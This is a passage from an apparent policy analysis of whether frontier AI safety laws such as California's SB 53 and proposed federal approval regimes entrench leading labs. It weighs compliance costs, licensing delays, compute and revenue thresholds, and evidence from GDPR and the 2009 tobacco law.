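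Some of this spending would happen without any law. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has reason to stop a competitor or a foreign government from stealing it. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Businesses that buy AI services also want models that resist hackers. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen brings in few customers, so the law is more likely to increase spending on those tests.

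Earlier bills would have required much more. SB 1047 would have made developers install cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down before training began, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for repeat offences. For a $100 million training run, that would have been $10 million, then $30 million. A newcomer could not have limited these duties by writing a short framework.

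SB 53 also became cheaper to comply with as it moved through the legislature. Besides removing the audit, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and allowed developers to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use instead of publishing them. The higher threshold matters most for competition, since a company with $200 million in revenue would have faced the full duties under the earlier text.

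California could still make compliance more expensive without passing another law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53 is how detailed a framework must be. If officials accept only long and specific frameworks, newly covered companies will have the most to add.

### Federal proposals for testing and approval

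Requiring approval before release would make delay, rather than paperwork, the main burden on developers. Three federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what a developer must wait for.

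Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, goes furthest towards licensing. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the leading labs already face some of the delay that approval would bring, and the act would mainly change how predictable that delay is and whether newcomers face it too.

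The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the power to stop models as a targeted emergency power and adds that states could adopt stronger rules. Most of the act's measures would begin only after 18 months. Developers would also become liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which could cost far more than any audit if a model caused serious damage.

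Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent checking organisations, as MONITOR does, but sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer whose model the government does not try to block should face costs closest to those of the state acts, plus an audit.

### Who has to wait

A delay does not always favour established labs. Suppose a new model earns $40 million in its first month and 10% less each month after that, as better models appear. Over its life it earns $400 million. The table shows how a three-month wait changes those earnings, before counting the salaries and computing bills the company pays while it waits.

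| Who waits three months | Change in the company's earnings |
|---|---|
| Only this company | −$108 million |
| This company and all its rivals | −$12 million |
| Only its rivals | +$120 million |

In the first case, rivals keep improving during the delay, so the company misses its three best months. The loss is about 70 times the $1.56 million cost of paperwork and an audit. In the second case, better models also arrive three months late, so the company earns the same $400 million three months later. At a discount rate of 1% a month, that costs it about $12 million. In the third case, the company is exempt and sells for three extra months before stronger competition arrives.

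A licensing law would therefore help a newcomer that it exempts, and hurt one that has to wait longer than the leading labs.

A first-time applicant is likely to wait longer, because it is new to the regulator and does not know what the regulator wants. For example, Wu and Liu, who were chief operating officer and chief executive of the self-driving vehicle start-up PerceptIn, describe a pilot programme in a European city that asked for a plan to reduce risks in 40 scenarios. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for the process. It took 400 working days and $200,000, because each answer from the engineers led the regulators to ask more questions.

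In Japan, PerceptIn spent more than 24 months and $500,000 preparing a project and winning officials' confidence, partly through a publicity campaign. Its compliance costs averaged $344,000 per deployment project, 2.3 times its average spending on research and development. A study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 a year for an AI product, about 17% of the €170,000 spent to develop it.

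PerceptIn's account covers one company's own costs for vehicles on public roads, so it cannot show whether a large manufacturer would have finished sooner. Peltzman's point about drug approval suggests that a larger company would at least have found the expense easier to bear. But Wu and Liu mainly blame the lack of a standard procedure, and they want an expert agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. A licensing law with published tests and fixed deadlines might have saved their company money, while one that left each regulator to decide what to ask next would have repeated the problem.

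The kind of evidence required could give newcomers an advantage. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft often ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could work for an AI model. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a regulator or the company's board decides. The reviewer assumes the model is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

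The simplest safety case argues that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. To support it, the developer consults experts about which abilities would be dangerous, tests for each of them and asks outsiders to look for any it missed. A model with significantly more dangerous abilities needs a different argument, either that its safeguards work or that it will not use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance of this kind for future systems.

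A company a year behind the leaders may therefore need only the simple argument, while the leaders must attempt the difficult one. If the leaders publish their safety cases, the company can also copy the parts that regulators accepted. It loses both advantages if it tries to overtake the leaders with a stronger model or if the successful safety cases stay confidential.

Pre-release approval could also create queues, as Sacks predicts. Regulators and developers would still have to build the capacity to review safety cases, and a new office with a few specialists might take months to review each one. Legislators could limit delays by setting a deadline after which a company may release its model unless the regulator objects, but a short-staffed regulator might then approve dangerous models or object to safe ones to gain time.

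The SAFE AI Act could also create a barrier by limiting the pace of development. It would allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The aim is probably to slow the leaders, and Amodei's own outline for legislation also includes waiting periods. But a challenger has to improve faster than the leader to catch up, so if both had to keep to the same rate of growth, the challenger would stay behind for as long as the limit lasted. To avoid this, the center would have to set a looser limit for developers behind the frontier, or none at all.

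The burden of a federal law depends heavily on which companies it covers. The original FRONTIER Act covered companies that spent heavily on AI research and development, which would let "smaller innovators" avoid unnecessary red tape, according to a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office. With such a test, paperwork and audits would be a small expense for every company covered. If the threshold were $1 billion in development spending, for example, an expense of $1.56 million would be less than 0.2% of that. A spending test does less to reduce the effect of delay, because a newcomer can spend $1 billion before it has anything to sell.

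## Whether size thresholds protect newcomers

The revenue threshold exempts most of the start-ups named as future rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic. A California Assembly committee added it to SB 53 in July 2025, originally at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". But the exemption lasts only while a company's revenue stays below the threshold, and the compute threshold is likely to cover more developers each year.

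### Which companies the thresholds catch

Placing a company in this table requires knowing how much compute was used to train its largest model and its whole corporate group's revenue in the previous calendar year. Private companies rarely publish either figure, so some of the placements are guesses.

| Position in December 2026 | Companies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Very large training runs and revenue well above $500 million |
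| Covered lightly | Possibly Moonshot, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence | Probably below the revenue line; training compute undisclosed |
| Near a line | Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Mistral, Z.ai | The first three have the revenue but perhaps not the compute; Mistral and Z.ai may be approaching both lines |
| Far below | Cohere, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | No sign of a training run above the line or of revenue near $500 million |

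The five companies with full duties are the ones that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calls the largest frontier developers. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the computing power behind AI models. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

It is hard to name a company that clearly has only the light duties, because they apply to developers with a huge training run and little revenue. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is a good candidate. China AI Map, an anonymous tracker and a weak source, put its annualised revenue at just over $200 million in mid-2026. Safe Superintelligence could also qualify without outsiders knowing, since a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. By October 2026 it had released no models, papers or products, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Its duties would be even lighter, because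 a developer that releases nothing does not have to write a transparency report.

Amazon's revenue is high enough that it would owe the full duties as soon as it started training a model above 10^26 FLOP. It had published a safety framework by February 2025, so it would have something to build on. The chipmaker Nvidia is in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates that training Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold.

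Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, could cross both thresholds. Its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round in September 2026, partly to pay for more training compute. It also mentions more than 125 enterprise customers, who would each have to pay about $4 million a year to bring in $500 million. Z.ai may be closer, with annualised revenue that China AI Map estimated at $300 million to $500 million. The same source estimated more than $150 million for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. All of these companies except perhaps Mistral would have exceeded the $100 million threshold in the earlier version of SB 53.

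Thinking Machines and Reflection AI are well-funded American start-ups whose models are far behind the best. In October 2026, Thinking Machines' two best models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The top five models scored between 54 and 58, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi scored 46. The state acts are unlikely to have caused this gap, because Thinking Machines is subject to at most the short list of duties.

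Investors also continue to back newcomers. Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 without a model or a product. Ineffable does not have to pay for the paperwork and audit, but the middle estimate for a year of both, $1.56 million, would be 0.14% of that sum. Regulation may still have kept some investors away, but a raise this large makes it hard to believe that it deters investors in general.

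### How many models exceed 10^26 FLOP

Nobody outside the labs knows how many models are above the compute threshold. In May 2026 CSIS, citing Epoch AI, counted three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It concludes that the state acts would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

An older Epoch AI list, which seems to stop in mid-2025, differs on individual models. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, above it, though it labels the Claude figure speculative. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is the only model on the list with a high-precision estimate above the threshold.

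The disagreement arises because most leading labs do not publish their training compute. If a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, outsiders can estimate the compute with a common approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × tokens of training data.

Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text) on 40 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold. With 200 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, just above it. A trillion-parameter model may still fall below the threshold, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

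Without those details, Epoch AI estimates compute from the chips a developer used and how long it used them, or from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-4.5's compute could be anywhere between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI does not use the benchmark method for reasoning models, which do extra computing when they answer, so compute is hardest to estimate for many of the newest models.

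CSIS's count of three is almost certainly too low. It includes no Anthropic model, yet Anthropic published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. Anthropic also spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

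Two forecasts from spring 2025 also suggest a higher number. The table gives their central estimates of how many models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by each date. The ranges for *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) are 90% prediction intervals, and those for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) run from a cautious scenario to an aggressive one.

| By the start of | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Epoch AI |
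|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2027 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2029 | 81 (45 to 148) | No figure |
| 2030 | No figure | More than 200 (61 to 528) |

The number of companies matters more for competition than the number of models, and it is smaller. If each developer had three such models, 30 models would come from ten companies. Epoch AI also counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, so it may miss obscure developers once 10^26 FLOP is no longer exceptional.

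### Why the compute line catches more developers over time

A training run of a fixed size gets cheaper as chips improve. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the $139 million run in the example will cost $48 million after three years and $23 million after five. A start-up that cannot afford to cross the threshold today might then do so with an ordinary funding round.

In its central scenario, Epoch AI assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise about a hundredfold in three years, to 10^28, to keep the same ratio to the largest run. A threshold that isn't raised therefore stops singling out the most advanced developers.

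If better training methods let a challenger match a covered lab's model with a third of the compute, the challenger may stay below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. This helps newcomers compete, but it also leaves dangerous models uncovered by the law.

Most of the extra companies that the compute threshold covers will have only light duties at first. A start-up that crosses it in 2027 with $60 million in revenue, and doubles its revenue every year, would earn $480 million in 2030 and $960 million in 2031, so its full duties would begin in 2032. Under the old $100 million revenue threshold, they would have begun in 2029. The higher revenue threshold gives this company three more years, but a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2025 would gain much less time.

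It is also unclear whether companies that adapt other developers' models must count the compute used to train the originals. JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative compute. If the original developer's compute counts towards the total, a start-up could be classed as a frontier developer after making modest changes to a very large open-weight model. The state could easily remove this risk by specifying that only a company's own compute counts.

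These totals would be difficult to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules rely on developers' self-reported figures. The state acts have the same weakness, which probably favours companies whose training runs attract little attention.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so other companies can sell access to the model and collect much of the revenue. The developer could therefore have a very popular model and still earn less than $500 million, so the revenue test favours open-weight developers over those that sell access themselves.

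Chinese companies show how far revenue can lag behind use. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026 they supplied all of the top five models, and six of the top ten, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models. All five were open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Yet Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenRouter's rankings exaggerate the Chinese share of all AI use because they exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. But they show strong competition for developers who care about price.

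The state acts may do little to restrain these competitors. Even if a court agreed that SB 53 applied to Moonshot, California would have to collect any fine from a company in Beijing. It could not fine an American cloud company for offering Moonshot's model, because SB 53 puts its duties on developers. Alibaba and Tencent may be more willing to comply because they have more business abroad to protect.

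Putting a foreign competitor on a federal trade blacklist would protect American labs from it far more than a framework law does. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* discusses adding Moonshot to one such blacklist, the entity list, and predicts that this would dissuade American companies from using its models. The article's reasons include Chinese companies' "much worse safety practices" and the risk that open weights spread dangerous abilities.

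Weak enforcement abroad makes a regulatory moat less likely, because cheap foreign models continue to compete with the established labs. But weak enforcement could still hurt an American newcomer. If Reflection AI passed both thresholds, it would have to pay for a framework and an audit, while a Chinese company with a similar open-weight model might ignore the law.

### What companies do just below a threshold

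American securities law offers a way to measure how much firms dislike crossing a size threshold. Several of its rules apply only to listed companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, exceeds a certain amount. If the rules are costly, some companies should keep their float just below that amount, a pattern economists call bunching.

In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) examined company filings from 1994 to 2018 and found bunching at three thresholds while the rules were in force. They found none at the same amounts in other years or at amounts with no rule attached. Companies near a threshold reduced their float mainly by paying out more to shareholders and borrowing to replace the money. These companies were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the float was measured.

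Borrowing more than it otherwise would costs a company something, and that cost reveals how much it will pay to avoid the rule. Suppose a company would have a float of *z* without the rule, the threshold is *T*, and complying costs *k* a year. If Φ is the yearly cost of shrinking the float from *z* to *T*, the company stays below the threshold when Φ is less than *k* and crosses it when Φ is greater. For the company that is exactly indifferent,

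*k* = Φ(*T* − *z*).

Ewens and colleagues estimated the indifferent company's *z* from the size of the bunching and took the cost of excess borrowing from earlier research. At the $75 million threshold, for example, that company would have had a float of about $95 million. Getting below the threshold raised its debt-to-assets ratio by 10.8 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that this extra debt cost it $122,000 a year.

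| Float threshold | What companies below it avoid | Natural float of the indifferent company | Estimated cost of the rules per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | An outside audit of internal controls, and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Several disclosure and control duties for newly listed companies | $838 million | $713,000 |

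The researchers then used data on audit fees to extend these estimates to companies of other sizes. For the median listed company, with a float of $102 million, disclosure and control rules together cost $293,000 a year. At a 7% discount rate, paying that every year indefinitely is equivalent to paying about $4.2 million today, or 4.1% of the company's market value. In the published article, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) raised the figure to 4.3%, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how they extended the estimates.

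A regulatory cost of 4% of market value explains little of the fall in the number of listed firms. The 2022 draft covers 21,066 venture-backed firms. Removing all the estimated regulatory costs would have raised their average yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%, which accounts for only 7.4% of the decline since before 2000. Removing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law behind the audit of internal controls, would have raised it only to 0.96%, partly because many of these firms were small enough to be exempt.

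The costs had even less effect on companies that were already listed. Ewens and colleagues think this is because these companies had already paid part of the cost and could not recover it by going private. If the same is true in AI, a framework law is more likely to discourage a newcomer than to drive out a lab that has already complied.

Other evidence suggests the burden was smaller. Dharmapala (2023) studied the $75 million threshold and found only modest bunching of companies just below it, nearly all before 2010. Companies may have learned to comply more cheaply, although weak bunching can also mean that a company's float is hard to control.

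### Compliance costs at mid-sized firms

Unlike bunching, which shows what companies will give up to avoid a particular rule, wage data can show the burden of all regulation at once. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. They combined the ratings with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By their strictest measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

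The share peaks at firms with around 500 employees. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise up to that size largely to exemptions for small firms. Larger firms can spread fixed costs over more employees and hire specialists who do the work more efficiently. The researchers found no evidence that uneven enforcement played a sizeable part.

The measure leaves out some costs that matter to a newcomer, including outside lawyers, one-off set-up costs and forgone opportunities. But it supports the critics' complaint that exemptions can leave medium-sized companies worst off, because they have lost the exemption but are not yet big enough to spread the cost.

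### A company close to $500 million in revenue

An AI company could reach $500 million in revenue with only a few hundred employees, near the size at which compliance costs are largest as a share of wages. If it had 500 employees earning an average of $400,000, the estimated $1.56 million for paperwork and an audit would equal 0.8% of its $200 million wage bill. That would be a noticeable addition to the 1.34% of wages that the average firm spends on complying with all regulation, but few companies would abandon a frontier model over it.

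The 4.1% estimate for listed companies does not apply to AI companies near the revenue threshold, because it is for a median company worth about $100 million and they are likely to be worth far more. Paying $1.56 million a year indefinitely is equivalent to paying about $22 million today, or roughly 0.1% of Mistral's €21 billion valuation in September 2026.

A company could try to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is much harder to manipulate than public float, as Ewens and colleagues note, and splitting the company would not help because affiliates' revenue counts. The company would have to turn away customers or delay sales. If it keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, giving up more than $3.1 million in sales would cost more than the $1.56 million it would save on compliance. Staying below the threshold would therefore be worthwhile only for a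 company expecting revenue between $500 million and about $503 million. If compliance cost $6.11 million, the high estimate, the range would extend to about $512 million.

Those ranges would widen if legislators also required companies above the same threshold to get approval before release. A company that expected to lose $108 million from a three-month wait, as in the earlier example, might give up as much as $216 million in sales to avoid it.

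## What privacy, tobacco and toy safety rules did to competition

Critics of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as a rule that strengthened the large companies it was meant to restrain, and the research partly supports them. Two American laws, on tobacco and on toys, offer a different test, because the leading tobacco company supported the first and the leading toy company found an easier way to comply with the second.

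The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It applies to organisations of any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including foreign companies that sell to them. Companies must collect no more data than they need, let people see and delete it, and report leaks. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law modestly improved privacy but reduced start-up activity and made digital markets more concentrated. Most research on the GDPR covers online businesses, especially advertising, which depend on personal data far more than most companies do. *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from the French privacy regulator CNIL, warns that applying those results to the whole economy would exaggerate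 the cost of compliance.

### Why websites dropped small suppliers

Websites typically rely on outside technology vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, and identified each site's vendors from the servers the browser contacted. They used a connection that made them appear to be in France.

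The team measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage market share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The team could not see prices or revenue, so it defined a vendor's share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors.

| | Just before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
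|---|---|---|---|
| Average vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Concentration index, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration index, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Websites cut the number of vendors they used by 15% in the first week after the privacy rules took effect, and vendor concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher among the sites that the researchers could compare. The published study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), notes that regulators scrutinised advertising vendors most.

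The index for all vendors is low because each website uses many of them, but some categories already had a dominant vendor. In audience measurement, where Google Analytics leads, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355 in the first week. American antitrust guidelines at the time treated a market scoring above 2,500 as highly concentrated, and regulators looked closely at mergers that added 100 points.

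Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, even though many websites dropped Google too. The averages imply that Google lost about 5% of its links, while all other vendors together lost about 18%. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*, Johnson said he wouldn't describe Google and Facebook as celebrating. The study has no data on prices, so it cannot show whether Google's profits rose.

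Websites rather than vendors made most of these cuts. Regulators could fine a site for unlawfully sharing data with its vendors, and Johnson and colleagues model this risk as a tax on the site's revenue. If a site sees a 10% chance of a fine equal to 4% of its revenue, it expects to lose 0.4% of its revenue. A vendor that brings in €1,000 and charges €998 was barely worth keeping before the law, but the expected fine on that revenue is €4, so the site drops it. A vendor that charges €900 for the same result keeps the business. In the model, the vendors with the highest costs also have the smallest market shares, so they lose their customers first.

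Large vendors may also have offered a better product or safer compliance, though the researchers did not measure either. When a site used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped only one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

User consent explains little of the rise in concentration, which was 17.8% among sites with a known consent tool and 16.8% among the others. Economists had expected consent to play a larger part, since people may agree more readily to share data with a company they know. Concentration rose more among vendors that probably handled personal data (19.3%) than among the rest (5.6%), as one would expect if websites were reacting to the privacy law.

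These findings partly support the worry that customers will avoid small AI suppliers even if the law exempts them. Websites dropped small vendors when a new law made them nervous. But they had a stronger reason to do so than an AI customer would, because they risked being fined themselves. A bank that buys a model from a developer with no safety framework does not break any of the three state acts.

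The reason the effect faded is less clear. European regulators did not fine websites over their vendors in 2018, so sites may have stopped worrying about fines. Sites under lax national regulators had returned to their old number of vendors by July, while those under strict ones took until the end of the year. But the vendor industry was probably growing anyway. By December, websites had restored only a third of their broken links with vendors, and most of the rebound came from new links.

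The study has no control group, because the GDPR also affected foreign websites with European visitors, and the researchers scanned the sites only once before the deadline. Such a sudden drop is hard to attribute to anything but the law, but the later figures mix the law's effect with the industry's growth. Two later events support the main finding. Johnson (2024), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reports that vendor use fell and concentration rose around a change to the industry's consent system in autumn 2020, and again around a French enforcement deadline in April 2021.

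*Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang, 2025) found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies between 2015 and 2020, after which the effect became very weak. Both results could be right, because social networks compete for users while vendors compete for websites' business.

### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

The GDPR may also have kept new products off the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. They report that when the law took effect, over a third of the available apps left the store and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

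Losing new apps probably does more harm than losing old ones. Developers know what their existing apps earn and withdraw those that would cost more than that to bring into line with the law, so most of the apps that leave have few users. But nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so a rule that deters them also prevents some hits. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

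The figure for departures is doubtful because, at about the same time, Google was clearing its store of outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules. Apple's App Store, where the GDPR also applied, shrank by only about 3% between the second and third quarters of 2018. CNIL likewise attributes the Play Store result to Google's own actions. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but judged that they came too early or too late to explain the departures.

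The evidence on new apps is better, since the number arriving fell by about half in both stores, but the decline began before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though a maturing app market could have caused some of the decline. The team also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not include developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect.

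Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, a safety framework law would not necessarily have a similar effect. One person can build a simple app cheaply, so legal fees may determine whether it is worth launching. Paperwork and an audit would add very little to the cost of developing a frontier model.

Venture capital is a closer comparison, because new AI labs depend on it. Johnson cites Jia, Jin and Wagman, who found that venture deals for EU technology companies fell by 26% after the GDPR deadline, measured mainly against the United States. Early-stage companies and those that rely on data lost the most. Some investors may have moved their money from Europe to America, which would make the gap larger than the fall in Europe. Investors in frontier AI have more reason to accept compliance costs, because the possible returns are so large, but they could react the same way to a law whose requirements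 they cannot predict.

### Profits at small and large companies

Profits provide a more direct measure of who paid for the GDPR. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries outside the EU, using data from 2011 to 2020. They used the fact that some industries sell far more to European consumers than others do. Each industry in each country received an exposure score:

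exposure = (EU share of the industry's sales to consumers) × (1 from 2018 onwards, 0 before).

Frey and Presidente tested whether profits fell more after 2018 in industries with a high EU share, as they should have if the GDPR reduced profits. Among technology companies, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits, while sales did not change. This effect on profits was no longer detectable from 2019, and there was no significant effect across all industries together.

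Most of the cost seems to have come from the one-off work of becoming compliant. Non-recurring expenses rose in the exposed technology industries, but ordinary operating expenses did not. Wage bills also rose, which fits the law's requirement that many companies have a data protection officer.

Whether profits fell more at small companies depends on how one measures size. Frey and Presidente found no difference when they measured it by sales. When they used the number of employees, the fall was about two percentage points larger at small companies, and when they used total assets, only small companies had a significant fall. The database contains too few small and unproductive firms to settle the question. Frey and Presidente advise caution about these results and do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the fall in profits.

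An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported much larger losses, with profits falling by 8% across all the companies it covered and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. The trade publication Tech Monitor quoted Frey at the time as saying that the law had "benefitted bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones". The published article has since replaced the 8% figure.

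Koski and Valmari's *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* also suggests that small companies fared worse. It compares European and American companies from 2014 to 2018. Profit margins at European companies that rely heavily on data grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at similar American ones, and small and medium-sized European companies did worst. Some of the American companies also had to comply with the GDPR, so the comparison may understate the cost.

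High compliance costs and weak enforcement can coexist, at least for a while. CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, accepts that large companies find it easier to comply, but argues that the two cannot coexist in the same country. However, because websites expected enforcement, they dropped vendors before regulators had fined any site for using them. An AI law could similarly impose its largest costs in the first year, when nobody knows how strict an attorney general will be.

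The GDPR imposes both fixed and variable costs. A data protection officer costs much the same however many customers a company has, but Johnson also cites an estimate that the law acted like a 20% tax on storing data. The GDPR also limits how companies may use data, one of their main inputs. The state AI acts do not limit how much data or computing power a developer may use, so they lack this part of the GDPR's effect.

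### The tobacco law that Philip Morris supported

The 2009 tobacco law is a clearer example of a market leader supporting its own regulation. In May 2004, Philip Morris endorsed a bill that would let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco, while smaller cigarette makers mostly opposed the legislation, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. President Obama signed the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* in June 2009. Before the law passed, Investor's Business Daily reported that Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28%.

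Philip Morris said it wanted tough but fair rules and less uncertainty. Its main rivals said FDA limits on new products would lock in its market share, as Associated Press' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill* reported. Like Philip Morris, health campaigners supported the law. American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *U.S. Senate Passes Historic Legislation to End Big Tobacco's Unfettered Access* (2009) celebrated the Senate's 79–17 vote. This combination of supporters resembled Yandle's alliance of Baptists and bootleggers. However, Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke* reported that some public health professionals opposed the law because they thought Philip Morris had largely shaped it.

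The rivals objected to specific clauses. Cigarettes on the market on 15 February 2007 could stay there without FDA review. To sell a newer product, a company needed the agency's permission or had to show that the product was substantially equivalent to an older one. It also needed permission to claim that a product was less harmful. Marlboro was already the leading brand, so Philip Morris had less need than its competitors to launch new products.

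Limits on advertising may have helped it further, because little-known brands need advertising more than famous ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg cite earlier research linking restrictions on cigarette advertising to higher market concentration.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the fees that pay for the FDA's tobacco regulation to rise from $235 million in 2010 to $712 million in 2019. These fees did not favour Philip Morris, because the law divides them largely according to market share. A company with half the cigarette market pays about half of the cigarette makers' bill. New York and Illinois could avoid burdening smaller AI developers by dividing their own regulatory costs in a similar way.

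The restrictions on new products slowed the market. A transitional rule let companies keep selling products introduced by late March 2011 while the FDA reviewed them, but later products had to wait for a decision. The agency cleared its first new cigarettes as substantially equivalent in June 2013. They belonged to Lorillard, a competitor of Philip Morris, so the rule did not shut out every rival.

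Philip Morris still had about half the cigarette market ten years after the law passed. Rivals had warned that the law would preserve its lead, and its stable share fits that prediction. But its share would also be stable if few smokers switched brands, and Reynolds's purchase of Lorillard in 2015 makes market shares before and after it harder to compare. Market shares alone therefore cannot show how much the law protected Philip Morris.

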